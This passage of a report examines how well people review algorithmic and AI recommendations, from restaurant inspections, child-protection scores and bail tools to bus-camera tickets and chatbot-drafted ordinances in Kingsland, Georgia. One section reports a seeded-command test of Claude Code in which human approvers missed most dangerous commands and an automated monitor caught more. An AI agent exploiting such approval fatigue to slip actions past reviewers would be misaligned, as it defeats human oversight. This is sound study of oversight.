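Restaurants ranked highly only by an algorithm averaged about five more violation points than those ranked highly only by inspectors, or roughly one extra violation of the most serious kind, such as insufficient refrigeration. The two algorithms performed almost equally well, so a simple average of past results may have been enough. However, the pilot was too small to rule out a difference between the algorithms of about four points in either direction.

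Inspectors were about half as likely to visit a restaurant chosen by an algorithm as one they had chosen themselves. They had time for only about 42% of the restaurants in the table, so not every unvisited restaurant represents an override. If they had worked down the list in order, they would have visited roughly 42% of each group. They overrode the list by going out of order to favor their own choices.

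Inspectors might have had good reasons for overriding the list, so Glaeser and colleagues checked whether doing so served the department's other goals. Inspectors most often said afterwards that the list ignored travel distance, but they frequently passed over an algorithm's choice that was closer than the restaurant they went to next. The restaurants they chose had gone slightly longer without an inspection, at 181 days compared with 153 to 165 for the algorithms' choices, but that difference could be due to chance. They also did not find more of the most serious violations or favour more popular restaurants. In the published article, Glaeser and colleagues accept that inspectors overrode the list partly to serve other goals, but they find no overall improvement in those goals.

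The inspectors may have been relying on rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood restaurants, older businesses and cheaper ones. The restaurants that only inspectors ranked highly averaged about seven years old, compared with two or three years for the algorithms' choices. Glaeser and colleagues consider this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. They think a general dislike of algorithms is a less likely explanation, because inspectors had not been told one was involved. Friendships with restaurant owners also seem an unlikely explanation, since the city moved inspectors to a new area every two years.

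Boston went on experimenting with targeted inspections for a few years, then returned to its old system.

### Fifty-five departments, all with discretion

Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 inspections departments to see whether Boston was unusual. Some had tried using data to set priorities, and all gave their inspectors considerable authority over where to go.

The preliminary draft reports on 29 departments covering 37 cities. About three-quarters were behind on their inspections. Seven had used a data-driven algorithm, and those that had tried sophisticated versions had returned to simpler ones. Most of the others thought they lacked the data or technical skill, although every department had records of its past inspections. In Boston's pilot, a simple average of such records did about as well as the more complex model.

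Managers gave sensible reasons for discretion. One said restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections around the start of the season, which software might not take into account. Others mentioned travel, and two said control over the working day helped prevent burnout. More than 70% rated the importance of discretion at four or five out of five.

Inspectors who had discretion often did not look at the advice at all. In one department, 39% of the 36 inspectors never used the algorithmic recommendations, and only four used them weekly. An override rate calculated from that department's visits would count recommendations that nobody had read along with those that inspectors had considered and rejected.

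### What the trials measure

A trial that gives advice to some officials and withholds it from others measures the joint result of the person and the tool, not the detection rate. Suppose staff decide 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases correctly on their own and 750 with a tool that is wrong in 200 cases. They could have reached 750 whether they caught few of the tool's errors or most of them, depending on how many of its correct recommendations they rejected.

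| | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 200) | Correct recommendations overridden (of 800) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 30 (15%) | 80 (10%) | 750 |
| Office B | 110 (55%) | 160 (20%) | 750 |

Office B catches almost four times as many errors as Office A, but a trial would show the same improvement of 50 decisions in both. It also wouldn't show that either office could have got 800 cases right by accepting every recommendation. To find that out, researchers need a third group in which the algorithm decides alone, or an estimate such as the one by Grimon and Mills.

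A child-protection score of 18 expresses a probability, so it is not necessarily wrong if the child comes to no harm. Measuring how often reviewers detect faulty scores therefore requires scores already known to be faulty, such as those that Allegheny County's software miscalculated for a time. The same limit applies to the trial behind *Triage Score* (2026), in which judges in four Utah counties decided on release after an arrest with or without a risk score.

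Boston's pilot recorded which of the recommended restaurants inspectors skipped, but nobody knows what they would have found there. Some of those restaurants may have been clean, in which case skipping them was the right decision.

All these tools produced a score or a ranked list for one decision at a time. None was an AI agent, so the trials give no direct evidence on how well people review an agent's work.

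### Why discretion may have helped in Colorado but not in Boston

The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Grimon and Mills compared staff who had the score with staff who did not. The Boston pilot gave lists to all its inspectors, so its result is disappointing mainly in comparison with what the algorithms could have achieved.

A rough calculation from the draft's figures suggests that Boston's lists still helped inspectors find violations. Restaurants that only inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 violation points. The visits inspectors actually made averaged about 9.2, because they included some of the algorithms' choices. Following the list in order would have averaged about 10.3, if the skipped restaurants resembled the ones they visited. On these figures, inspectors who overrode the list found about a tenth fewer violation points than they would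 have by following it, but more than they would have by visiting only their own choices. This is consistent with the published article, which says that the gains in prediction did not "fully" translate into better decisions.

Other explanations are conjecture, because none of the trials tested them separately. One is that the Colorado teams had important information that the algorithm lacked. They had heard the latest allegation, which the score did not include. Boston's inspectors may have had less to add. They had not seen most of the restaurants for months, and the algorithms already used the results of earlier visits. The data-rich version could also use a restaurant's type and price range, which were among the clues inspectors relied on.

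The form of the advice may matter too. In Colorado, the score was one more fact for a team to discuss. Staff had helped to design the tool, and their training included an example of a high-scoring child whom they should not investigate. Boston's inspectors received a list of restaurants to visit, with no reason given for each choice. They might have been more willing to change their plans if they had known, for example, that a restaurant had failed its last three inspections.

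Working in a group could also have helped, because a social worker who wanted to disregard a high score had to persuade several colleagues, while an inspector could just drive somewhere else. But group discussion cannot be the whole explanation, because Douglas County's caseworkers also decided in teams, with a very similar tool, and the score seems to have changed few of their decisions.

Finally, violation points may be a poor measure of how well an inspection programme works. Some inspectors are stricter than others, so a restaurant's bad record may partly reflect who inspected it. Glaeser and colleagues (2019) also found that the algorithms were more likely than inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, which some departments would consider unfair. An inspector who skipped such a restaurant to avoid that unfairness would have found fewer violations but might still have made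 the better decision. The pilot offers no evidence that inspectors reasoned this way.

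## What the records of working systems show about overrides

Records from systems in everyday use can show how staff respond specifically to wrong recommendations, which the trials could not, but only if someone can establish which recommendations were wrong. When a software fault gave some families in Allegheny County the wrong risk score, call workers rejected 43% of the resulting false "investigate" flags. In a study of bail decisions, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Drivers in New York City received about 3,800 mistaken bus-camera tickets, although the city says a person reviews each one.

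### What a log leaves out

A log of recommendations and final decisions is enough to calculate an override rate. Judging whether the overrides were correct also requires knowing the right answer, which the decision often prevents anyone from learning. If a screener overrides an "investigate" flag, nobody visits the family, and the county may never learn what a visit would have found. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns whether that person would have come back for trial. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions determine which cases have outcomes that can be observed.

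Later reports of maltreatment are an imperfect substitute, as in the Northampton County trial, because some families may have problems that nobody notices.

A log that doesn't record outcomes can still show in which direction staff override recommendations, and for whom. Canadian prisons use a custody rating scale to help set each prisoner's security level, and the scale matches the final level 75% of the time, according to parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca (2023). For Black prisoners, staff chose a lower level than the scale indicated in 16% of cases and a higher one in 9%. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which judges in Kentucky's bail courts, by contrast, overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Each pattern gives an agency a reason to examine the overrides, though neither proves they were mistaken, since the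 staff or judges may have known something relevant.

### The Allegheny fault

A fault in Allegheny County's screening tool made it possible to identify some of the tool's wrong recommendations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, describes the fault using county records from January 2015 to December 2017. The county began using the tool in August 2016. The study covers 11,802 referrals. It excludes calls that the law required the county to investigate, calls about families already under investigation, and calls without a score.

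At that time the tool made two predictions for each child, removal from home and another report to the hotline, and displayed the highest score for any child on the call. A removal score of 18 or more also produced a "mandatory screen-in" flag, but a call worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

The fault was in the database queries that supplied the tool's inputs. Some wrongly returned zero, so the software could treat a family as having no record of a particular kind when it had one. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some differed enough to add or remove a flag. A few of the differences came from information that changed after the call, such as who the alleged abuser was, rather than from errors.

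| Referrals after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Workers saw a mandatory flag | 66% |
| Workers saw a flag that the recalculated score did not justify | 57% |
| The recalculated score justified a flag, whether or not workers saw one | 71% |

Workers therefore overrode 43% of the unjustified flags. They overrode roughly 29% of the justified ones, since the 71% rate was about the same whatever score they saw. The gap of about 14 percentage points suggests that workers could tell the two apart to some extent, although they still investigated most of the families with unjustified flags. Few public agencies have a comparable estimate of how staff treat good and bad recommendations.

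These figures only approximate a detection rate and a false override rate, because a correctly calculated score can still lead to the wrong decision. A family with a low score may need a visit because of what the caller said, and a family with a high score may not need one. Some families with unjustified flags would have had a visit anyway, so the 57% does not measure how many visits the false flags caused.

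Workers were better at avoiding errors of omission, when the displayed score was too low, than errors of commission, when it was too high. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, they investigated families who should have had a flag about as often as families who did have one. When the score was too high, investigation rates did not clearly differ except among the very highest scores.

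The later visits support this. Among families with scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those they visited in the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the others. The county does not normally show investigators the score, so they were probably not just repeating it. But this evidence covers only the families the workers chose to investigate.

### Why the call workers resisted the wrong scores

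De-Arteaga and colleagues think the most important reason was that workers had other information. They had heard the call and could open the county's data system, which holds hundreds of items about the people involved. When the tool wrongly counted a family's past contact with child protection as zero, the correct figure was still in that system. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff hired later, whom the study could not test, might be less practised at reading the raw records.

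The tool displayed a score without explanation or inputs. If the screen had shown the inputs, workers might have spotted the false zeros and reported the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues also consider that workers might instead have trusted the neat summary and stopped opening the original records.

The workers could have produced these results without noticing that a score was wrong. The recalculated score came from records they could read themselves, so anyone who read the file closely and gave the displayed score little weight would appear to be correcting it. But the workers did not ignore the tool. After it was introduced, the share of families investigated rose from 58% to 71% among those whose recalculated score justified a flag, while the overall share stayed at around 45%.

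The screeners' corrections also seem not to have exposed the fault, which the county discovered only some time after the tool came into use. Overriding one odd score protects one family, but finding the broken query would have required comparing many displayed scores with the underlying records. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of oversight "systemic". Outsiders could study the fault only because the county chose to disclose it.

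### Bail judges and the quality of their overrides

The Allegheny study shows how staff treated miscalculated scores, but not whether they improved on correctly calculated ones. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines that latter question for judges who can override an algorithm's bail recommendation. These tools predict whether a defendant, if released, will miss court or be arrested again.

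To get around the missing outcomes, the three economists developed quasi-experimental methods, which use differences that arise without a planned experiment. In bail research, those differences usually come from how cases are assigned to judges. If defendants are assigned more or less at random, a strict judge and a lenient one see similar people, and the lenient judge's releases show what happens to some of the people the strict judge would have jailed.

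Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 1,000 defendants. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 90 miss court or are arrested again. The lenient judge releases 800, of whom 150 do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, plus 200 more, then those 200 account for the extra 60 failures, a risk of 30%. The calculation is unreliable if the strict judge would release some people the lenient judge would not. It also gives no direct information about the 200 people neither judge releases, so researchers have to extrapolate.

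A judge's overrides can then be compared with random choice and with the algorithm's own ranking. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 1,000 people, of whom 150 would go on to miss court or be arrested, and a judge jails 100 of the 1,000 anyway. Jailing 100 at random would catch about 15 of the 150. Jailing the 100 with the highest risk scores might catch 25. A judge who catches 20 did better than chance but worse than the algorithm would have.

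Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges underperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% outperformed it in both accuracy and fairness. They also estimate that most of the judges made override decisions that were no better than random. The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides, so a judge in that group could have been right in many individual cases and still done worse than the algorithm overall.

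The two studies are compatible, because call workers who read the files could resist scores based on missing data and still wrongly override correct ones. It is unknown whether Allegheny's workers were right to reject roughly 29% of the justified flags.

### Choosing reviewers by their record

If the skill of overriding is this unevenly spread, an agency's average reviewer is a poor guide to what review can achieve. Most of the benefit might come from a few people, and if everyone has the same power to override, the other reviewers' overrides could cancel it out. In the bail study's proportions, an office of ten would have one person whose overrides improved on the system's recommendations. The proportion may well differ in a permit office or a control room, but an agency should at least evaluate its reviewers individually.

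Finding the reviewers who override well takes more than ranking everyone and keeping the top scorers. Suppose 20 reviewers each make 50 overrides, the agency later learns the right answer in every case, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of being right on each override. There is about a 70% chance that at least one of them will get 31 or more right (62%) by luck. An agency would need to check its top scorers on new cases before relying on them, but many reviewers will not make 50 overrides with known outcomes in a year.

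How reviewers reach their decisions may be a useful clue where numbers are scarce. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the high-performing judges made more use of relevant private information (facts the algorithm did not have) and were less likely to overreact to highly salient events. For example, a child-protection screener who overrides a low score because the caller described a new injury is using private information, while one who does so because a similar family was in the news last week may be overreacting. The two overrides would look the same in a log that recorded only the decision.

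### Low override rates in Poland and Catalonia

Staff at some agencies rarely override the tools they use. In Poland's job centres, a profiling tool sorted unemployed people into three groups, and early statistics showed that clerks changed just under 1 in 100 results, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. In Catalonia's prisons, a senior official said in an interview that staff agree with a reoffending risk tool "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. The Catalan figure is an estimate, not a count from a log.

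As with the incident summaries in Raleigh, a low override rate can mean either that the advice is excellent or that staff are rubber-stamping it. If a system is wrong once in 100 cases, a perfect reviewer overrides 1% of its recommendations, but a clerk who approves nearly everything from a much worse system may also override 1%. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of the system's accuracy or how the staff work.

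In Poland, that evidence suggests rubber-stamping. The tool calculated a profile from 24 pieces of information, and about a third of people fell into the third profile, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute. In practice, job centres offered these people little help. The EDPS report described how heavy workloads and pressure from some managers discouraged overrides. AlgorithmWatch reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. It would be odd for staff to accept over 99% of the tool's results on merit when so many offices were dissatisfied with it, although a tool can be accurate without being useful. The national audit office also found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory.

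The national rate hid large differences between offices. In many, staff in effect let the computer decide, while others treated its result as one part of a wider assessment. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same tool, attributes the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology as well as to individual psychology. Retraining clerks would therefore have addressed only some of these influences, because their workload and supervision would have stayed the same.

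Polish clerks may also have changed some outcomes without recording an override. During the computer-based interview, they had to fit a person's answers into fixed lists, such as the 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person wanted. If a clerk did this by choosing a different option, the log would have shown the clerk agreeing with the computer.

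The Catalan case is harder to interpret. Psychologists, social workers and other staff rate each prisoner on 10 or 43 items, the software turns the ratings into a low, medium or high risk, and about 100 "validators" decide whether the result fits. Because the software and the validators start from the same ratings, some agreement is to be expected. Carlos Castillo, who has studied the tool, considers it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than they are. In a summary of his research, he also calls it useful for consistency. If he is right, validators could often have good reasons to agree with it.

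The published results, however, leave plenty of room to disagree with the tool's ratings. An official report from 2014 gave the tool a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%. On the standard definitions, it rated 77% of those who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. If 110 of 1,000 released prisoners reoffend, the tool would rate 85 of them as medium or high risk, along with 383 people who do not reoffend. Only 18% of the people with those ratings would reoffend, which matches an outside researcher's finding that 82% of such predictions were wrong. Validators who accepted a medium rating were not necessarily mistaken, because it is a warning rather than a forecast. The data are also limited and predate changes to the tool. According to the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, they cover 410 prisoners on temporary release in 2010.

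Agreement rates also leave out people without a valid rating. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 79% of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022 had no valid risk assessment at the time, either because it had expired or because they had never been assessed.

### New York's bus-camera tickets

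Cameras on New York City buses use AI to spot vehicles that block bus lanes and bus stops, and fines run from $50 to $250. The city's Department of Transportation says a person reviews every ticket its automated cameras generate. The reviewer has direct evidence of the violation, yet cameras on a few routes mistakenly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles, nearly 900 of them legally parked, according to Motor1.

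The rest, about 3,000 tickets, were issued during what should have been a 60-day warning period for new enforcement zones, according to The Public's Radio. Many of those drivers may have been blocking the bus lane, so a reviewer could have watched the video carefully and still approved the ticket. To catch the error, the reviewer needed a list of routes and the date fines began on each.

The mistaken tickets for legally parked cars should have been easier to catch. One driver, Cuji, told NBC New York that the picture on the ticket clearly showed the car "before the line". The department would not say how its reviewers missed such errors or how many reviewers it has. Published accounts do not make clear whether drivers' complaints or an internal check first exposed the problem. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the buses, said it had reversed all the mistaken tickets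 and was refunding payments.

Volume may be part of the explanation. The city's red-light, speed and bus-lane cameras together issue more than 40,000 violations a day, NBC New York reports. If each review took 30 seconds, that would be 333 hours of work daily, or about 42 people reviewing tickets for eight hours without a break. Parking in bus stops alone produced 70,000 tickets in one month, according to Streetsblog NYC (2025). The camera programme has since spread to more bus routes, reaching 62 by May 2026, according to MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement Fines Begin Friday, May 15* (2026).

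The 3,800 figure is not enough to calculate a detection rate, because it counts errors that reviewers missed and the city has not published how many they caught. It also may not include scattered mistakes on correctly programmed routes, which would be harder to find than thousands of errors with a common cause.

The camera vendor, Hayden AI, said that the problem "had nothing to do with the AI" and came from configuration. A wrongly ticketed driver gets the same fine either way. Allegheny's fault was also outside the predictive model, in the queries that supplied its data. Testing a model's accuracy before purchase might not have revealed either problem. A sudden run of tickets at a legal parking spot, or on a route still in its warning period, is easier to see in a daily count by location than by reviewing photographs one at a time.

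### Approval logs for AI agents

The systems above all produced one score, rating or ticket at a time. For AI agents, the most detailed published records come from software development. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs computer code, and in its manual mode it asks permission before certain actions. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presents a plan for approval, they reject 39%.

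The 97% figure is ambiguous in the same way as the Polish one, since most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic also ran what amounts to a seeded error test. In a test environment, 1,053 paid professional testers used the agent, and partway through each session Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. This is direct evidence of the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues warn about.

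An automated check blocked 89% of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the check allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point, to 89.6% (943 commands). Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check its default, and it did not report how many safe commands the testers refused. The testers also had no project of their own to protect and may have cared less about damage than an employee would.

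Approval logs also omit actions that users no longer review. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have ever used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about a common type of command. These users may still be paying attention. Experienced users let the agent work for longer but interrupt it more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. The Decoder, covering the same Anthropic research, says the increase is small. These users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent, and a count of approvals does not measure how well they monitor it.

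No city or utility appears to have published a comparable log for an agent, and the programmers' figures apply only partly. A water manager who approves three repair orders a day will not tire as quickly as a programmer who answers hundreds of requests. The testers' early rate of 17% is a closer comparison, though the manager knows the streets and pipes and would have to answer for a wasted excavation. But the manager's task may be harder, because the dangerous command was visible in the request, while the wrong pipe record in the leak-detection example was not.

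Comparing plans with single commands is probably more useful to a public agency than either rate alone. People may reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, so the 39% doesn't measure errors caught. But it shows that users will object when a request is infrequent and concerns something they understand. A utility that asked its manager to approve every database lookup an agent made could expect an approval rate closer to the 97%.

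## Case reports: drafted ordinances, lead pipes and a school gun alert

A case report follows one decision from the AI system's output to its consequences, so it can show where a review went wrong. In Kingsland, Georgia, the water superintendent read an AI-drafted ordinance before the council voted on it, but the adopted rules included an annual charge that he later called a mistake. In Flint, Michigan, officials stopped using a model that had been finding lead pipes, and crews then dug at thousands of houses that had none. In Baltimore County, Maryland, reviewers correctly cancelled a false gun alert, but armed police handcuffed the student anyway.

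These cases don't show how often review fails, because journalists write about striking failures and not about ordinances that a clerk quietly corrects. They also provide little evidence about AI agents, because Kingsland's city manager used a chatbot to draft text, Flint's model ranked addresses, and the school's software raised single alarms.

### Kingsland's 1,974 conversations

Lee Spell has managed Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people, since 2014. He often does work that would otherwise go to an in-house lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. In the autumn of 2026 the journalist Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for transcripts of chatbot sessions that officials had used in making laws. Some refused, a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions, and many were still searching when he published his report, *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (Transformer,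 2026). Spell handed over the whole history of his free ChatGPT account, 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026.

Kingsland may not be representative of the other cities Hsieh wrote to, because it is unusual for an official to hand over everything. The city may be more open than the others without being more careless. More than 40% of American public employees used AI tools at work in 2025, according to figures Transformer cites, but nobody knows how many used them to draft laws. Most later accounts of the case repeat Hsieh's reporting without independently confirming it, though the city's notice and zoning code support parts of it.

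Spell at first used ChatGPT mainly to correct emails, according to the Uruguayan newspaper El País. By the spring of 2025 he was opening several chats almost every weekday, Tom's Hardware reports. That November he asked ChatGPT for a policy to comply with Title VI, a federal law against discrimination. His request was a single sentence that contained no facts about Kingsland except its name. The council adopted the policy 4–0 four days later.

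### The backflow ordinance

Backflow happens when used or contaminated water runs backwards into the drinking-water pipes. Utilities require some customers to install devices that prevent it. In October 2025, Spell sent ChatGPT a one-sentence request for a backflow ordinance.

ChatGPT produced a draft and offered a fuller version with definitions and a transition plan. Spell answered "yes" 40 seconds later. He answered "yes" again when ChatGPT offered a companion resolution to set fees and inspection periods, and a third time when it offered a guide for city staff and customers. The exchange took three minutes, according to El País, and the council approved the package almost word for word two weeks later.

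The speed of those replies is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because Spell was accepting offers to write something and had two weeks to read the results. But the offers also widened the task. He had asked for an ordinance, and within three minutes he also had a schedule of charges. An official who had not settled the charges beforehand would have no figures to compare with ChatGPT's and could only judge whether they looked reasonable.

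Tom's Hardware suggests that the chatbot's proposals were easier to accept because it tended to offer the next step. ChatGPT's default model had changed to GPT-5 two months earlier, which fits that explanation. Spell's growing familiarity with the tool would also explain it.

The superintendent, Brian Gaddy, was well placed to check the package because his department would have to run the scheme. He told Hsieh that he had read the ordinance before it went to the council, but he did not recognise its $50 inspection fee. He also said the $25 annual registration fee for each device was an error, because customers were supposed to pay it once. Under the adopted wording, a business with four devices would pay $1,000 in registration fees over ten years instead of $100.

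Gaddy's failure to recognise the $50 fee could be a lapse of memory, since Hsieh was asking about a document from the previous year. The annual fee is stronger evidence, because the council adopted a rule that the responsible official says is wrong. Gaddy may have read the ordinance but not the separate fee resolution that ChatGPT had offered. He may also have read both and passed over the word "annual", since many cities charge yearly fees. To catch the error, he needed to compare each charge with a list of what his department meant to collect, and careful reading alone might not have prompted him to do that.

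Other numbers in Kingsland's rules have equally uncertain origins. El País reports that ChatGPT added a rule to an ordinance on tiny homes requiring them to stand at least 500 feet from existing single-family subdivisions. Spell could not remember whether he or the chatbot had chosen the distance. When Hsieh asked him why a resolution pausing apartment building included a particular provision, Spell replied that Hsieh would have to ask GPT. The newspaper's columnist argues that setting a fee or a distance is a political decision, even when it is part of a drafting job. That seems right, so each number in a draft should have a person who chose it and can explain why, and a reviewer can check for that.

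### The data-centre ordinance

On 23 December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT data-centre rules that officials had proposed in DeKalb County, near Atlanta, and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. He had heard talk of a possible data centre and wanted standards in place first. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. It wrote and edited most of the final document, including the preamble and the rules on generator testing. The noise limits and the requirement for closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water, came from DeKalb's draft.

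The council passed the ordinance 3–0 on 9 March 2026, with one member absent. Before the vote, a council member praised the work and said they did not know who had put it together.

DeKalb's commissioners began discussing data-centre regulations in July 2025 and rejected them unanimously in June 2026, according to WABE's *DeKalb Commission denies data center regulations* (2026). If these were the rules that Spell copied, as seems likely, Kingsland took 76 days to adopt a version of a text that DeKalb debated for about a year and turned down. DeKalb's objections may not have applied in Kingsland, but a reviewer who knew that the source was only a proposal would have had reason to read it more sceptically than an established law.

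Parts of the ordinance did not fit the city. It allowed data centres of more than 100,000 square feet only in "Light Industrial and Heavy Industrial" districts, and only with a special permit. A published copy of the zoning code, the City of Kingsland's *Establishment of Districts*, lists a "Wholesale and Light Industrial" district and a "General Industrial" district, but no heavy industrial district. Read literally, the ordinance would have allowed large data centres in the lighter of the city's two industrial districts but not the other, which the council presumably did not intend.

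The mistaken name could have come from ChatGPT or from the DeKalb draft, and a person adapting another county's rules by hand could easily have copied it. The code's list has only 21 entries, so anyone who compared the ordinance with it would have found the problem in a minute or two. Mila Gascó-Hernández, a University at Albany researcher who studies how local governments use AI, told Hsieh that she sees public employees use AI output without reading it or adapting it to their local context.

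The ordinance also let the city manager approve an alternative to closed-loop cooling if an engineer certified that it would save as much water. In Kingsland, the planning commission or the council usually holds that kind of power, according to Tom's Hardware. A clause like this can be clear and legally sound and still move a decision from elected officials to an employee. The city manager was also the person reviewing the draft, which is a good reason for someone else to check clauses that would give the reviewer more power.

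### The missing hearing

The most serious problem was that Kingsland held no hearing on the data-centre ordinance. Georgia law requires a local government to hold a hearing before a zoning decision and to publish notice of the hearing 15 to 45 days beforehand, according to the statute text in a Georgia General Assembly bill.

Spell told Hsieh that the law may not have required one, because the ordinance did not explicitly amend the zoning code. That argument is difficult to make under the City of Kingsland's own code, which defines a zoning decision to include adopting or repealing "a zoning ordinance", as well as changing the code's text. An ordinance that sets which districts may contain data centres, and how far they must stand from homes, looks much like zoning. The council repealed the ordinance before anyone settled the legal question.

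Eleven days after the vote, a businessman, Kirk Tovey, asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. The city would have had to annex part of the site. Emily Floore of the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper raised the problem in April, when she told Spell that the council had skipped the hearing. Later that day, while using ChatGPT on a follow-up email to her, Spell asked it to "reword this without sound like we broke the law", according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026).

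The commander of the nearby naval submarine base also urged the city to hold off on Tovey's request. The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) reports that Tovey withdrew the request on 4 May amid concerns about the environment. The same day, the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. According to its notice, staff had reviewed the ordinance and found that it needed more work, including on how it fitted the city's zoning rules. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) quotes Spell's apology for an "unintentional procedural oversight". ChatGPT had drafted the apology, and Spell had asked it whether the text looked AI-created.

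On 11 May the council went beyond a suspension, voting 4–0 to rescind the ordinance and stopping data-centre applications for 365 days. Staff had reviewed the ordinance for its fit with the zoning code only after a large development drew attention to it, two months after it became law. Faults in an ordinance that drew less attention might have gone uncorrected for years.

ChatGPT only partly explains the missing hearing, since a council can also forget to hold one for an ordinance that a lawyer wrote. But when drafting takes months, planners, lawyers and neighbours have more chances to ask what the procedure is. They have fewer when ChatGPT produces a finished-looking draft in a minute, unless the city schedules those checks.

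### What Kingsland's reviewers could have checked

Spell rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was making the city's laws. It may look that way, he told Hsieh, "but every single ordinance does get human review." That could be true of every ordinance described here, since Spell saw the drafts, Gaddy read at least one, and the council voted. The value of that review depends on whether anyone compared the drafts with outside information.

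| Reviewer | What they could have compared | What the comparison could have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| City manager | The draft with his own request and the DeKalb rules | Fees and distances that nobody had chosen |
| Water superintendent | Every charge with the department's intended charges | The annual fee that customers should pay once |
| Planning staff | District names and procedure with the zoning code and state law | The district that does not exist and the missing hearing |
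| Council members | New powers with the existing division of duties | The manager's power to waive closed-loop cooling |

Each comparison needs a document that the reviewer already has or can get quickly, and none requires knowing how ChatGPT works. But the superintendent could not be expected to notice a missing zoning hearing, and a planner would not know how often customers were meant to pay for registering a device. A general assurance that "a person reviewed it" does not show which errors that person could have caught, because even a careful reader may have known enough to catch only one of them.

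Officials elsewhere in Georgia have given similar assurances. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Should officials use AI to write laws?* reports that Fulton County Commissioner Dana Barrett claimed AI had written four resolutions on the commission's agenda, including proposals on public comment and ethics. One sponsor, Marvin Arrington Jr., neither confirmed nor denied it. Another, Commissioner Ellis, said that he used technology to refine his ideas and that the county attorney's office reviews all such work. Barrett relied on an AI-detection tool, which can mistake human writing for a machine's, so her claim is far from proved. But her proposed remedy, a committee where people can question and change a draft before the vote, does not depend on who wrote the text. A county attorney should catch a conflict with state law but has no particular reason to question an unwise policy that is lawful.

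Statesboro's planning commission unanimously recommended a data-centre ordinance that would have allowed sites of up to 200 acres. Council members and an environmental commission then suggested changes, and the council held an extra public hearing that its rules did not require. The version it passed, 3–1, limited sites to 50 acres and banned the largest type of data centre, according to the Statesboro Herald's *Statesboro council approves data centers ordinance after hearing opposed citizens*. Nothing suggests that AI wrote the draft, and most of the changes were political choices, not corrections. But the case shows that further review can change a draft, since the original would have passed if only the planning commission's approval had been required.

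### Everett: errors that stayed out of the final draft

Staff in Everett, Washington, also used ChatGPT for city business. Public records of their chats show that they had it write an Instagram post and asked it about housing supply, gunshot-detection tools and the aims of a disaster recovery plan. One employee uploaded a draft ordinance to protect tenants and asked which policy questions the city should consider, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025).

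That last request reverses the roles in Kingsland, because Everett already had a draft and asked the chatbot to raise questions about it. This is less risky than having a chatbot write the clauses, since a bad clause may become law if nobody notices it, while a bad question wastes only a few minutes. Staff may still overlook a question the chatbot left out if they assume its list is complete, but they don't have to find errors in fluent text to stay in control of the decision.

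Everett's ChatGPT output reportedly also contained errors in planning figures, but the errors did not reach the final draft. That is a better outcome than Kingsland's, but it does not by itself show that review worked. An employee may have checked the figures against the city's data and corrected them, or someone may have cut the passage to save space without noticing the errors. In the second case, the office avoided the errors by luck and could publish a wrong figure the following week.

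Who caught the errors in a draft, and how, matters more than the clean final version. A planner who knows the local housing count may recognise a wrong total at once but miss a plausible error in a table about another city. An employee who traces every figure to its source could catch both. A city that wants to learn from a near miss should keep the wrong figure, the name of the person who noticed it, and the document that showed it was wrong, because finished drafts don't include them.

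Planning figures are also easier to check than most of an ordinance. The number of homes in a city is a matter of fact, but no reference book gives the correct distance between tiny homes and a subdivision. Even if Everett succeeded with numbers, that would be little evidence of how its staff would handle a clause like Kingsland's cooling waiver.

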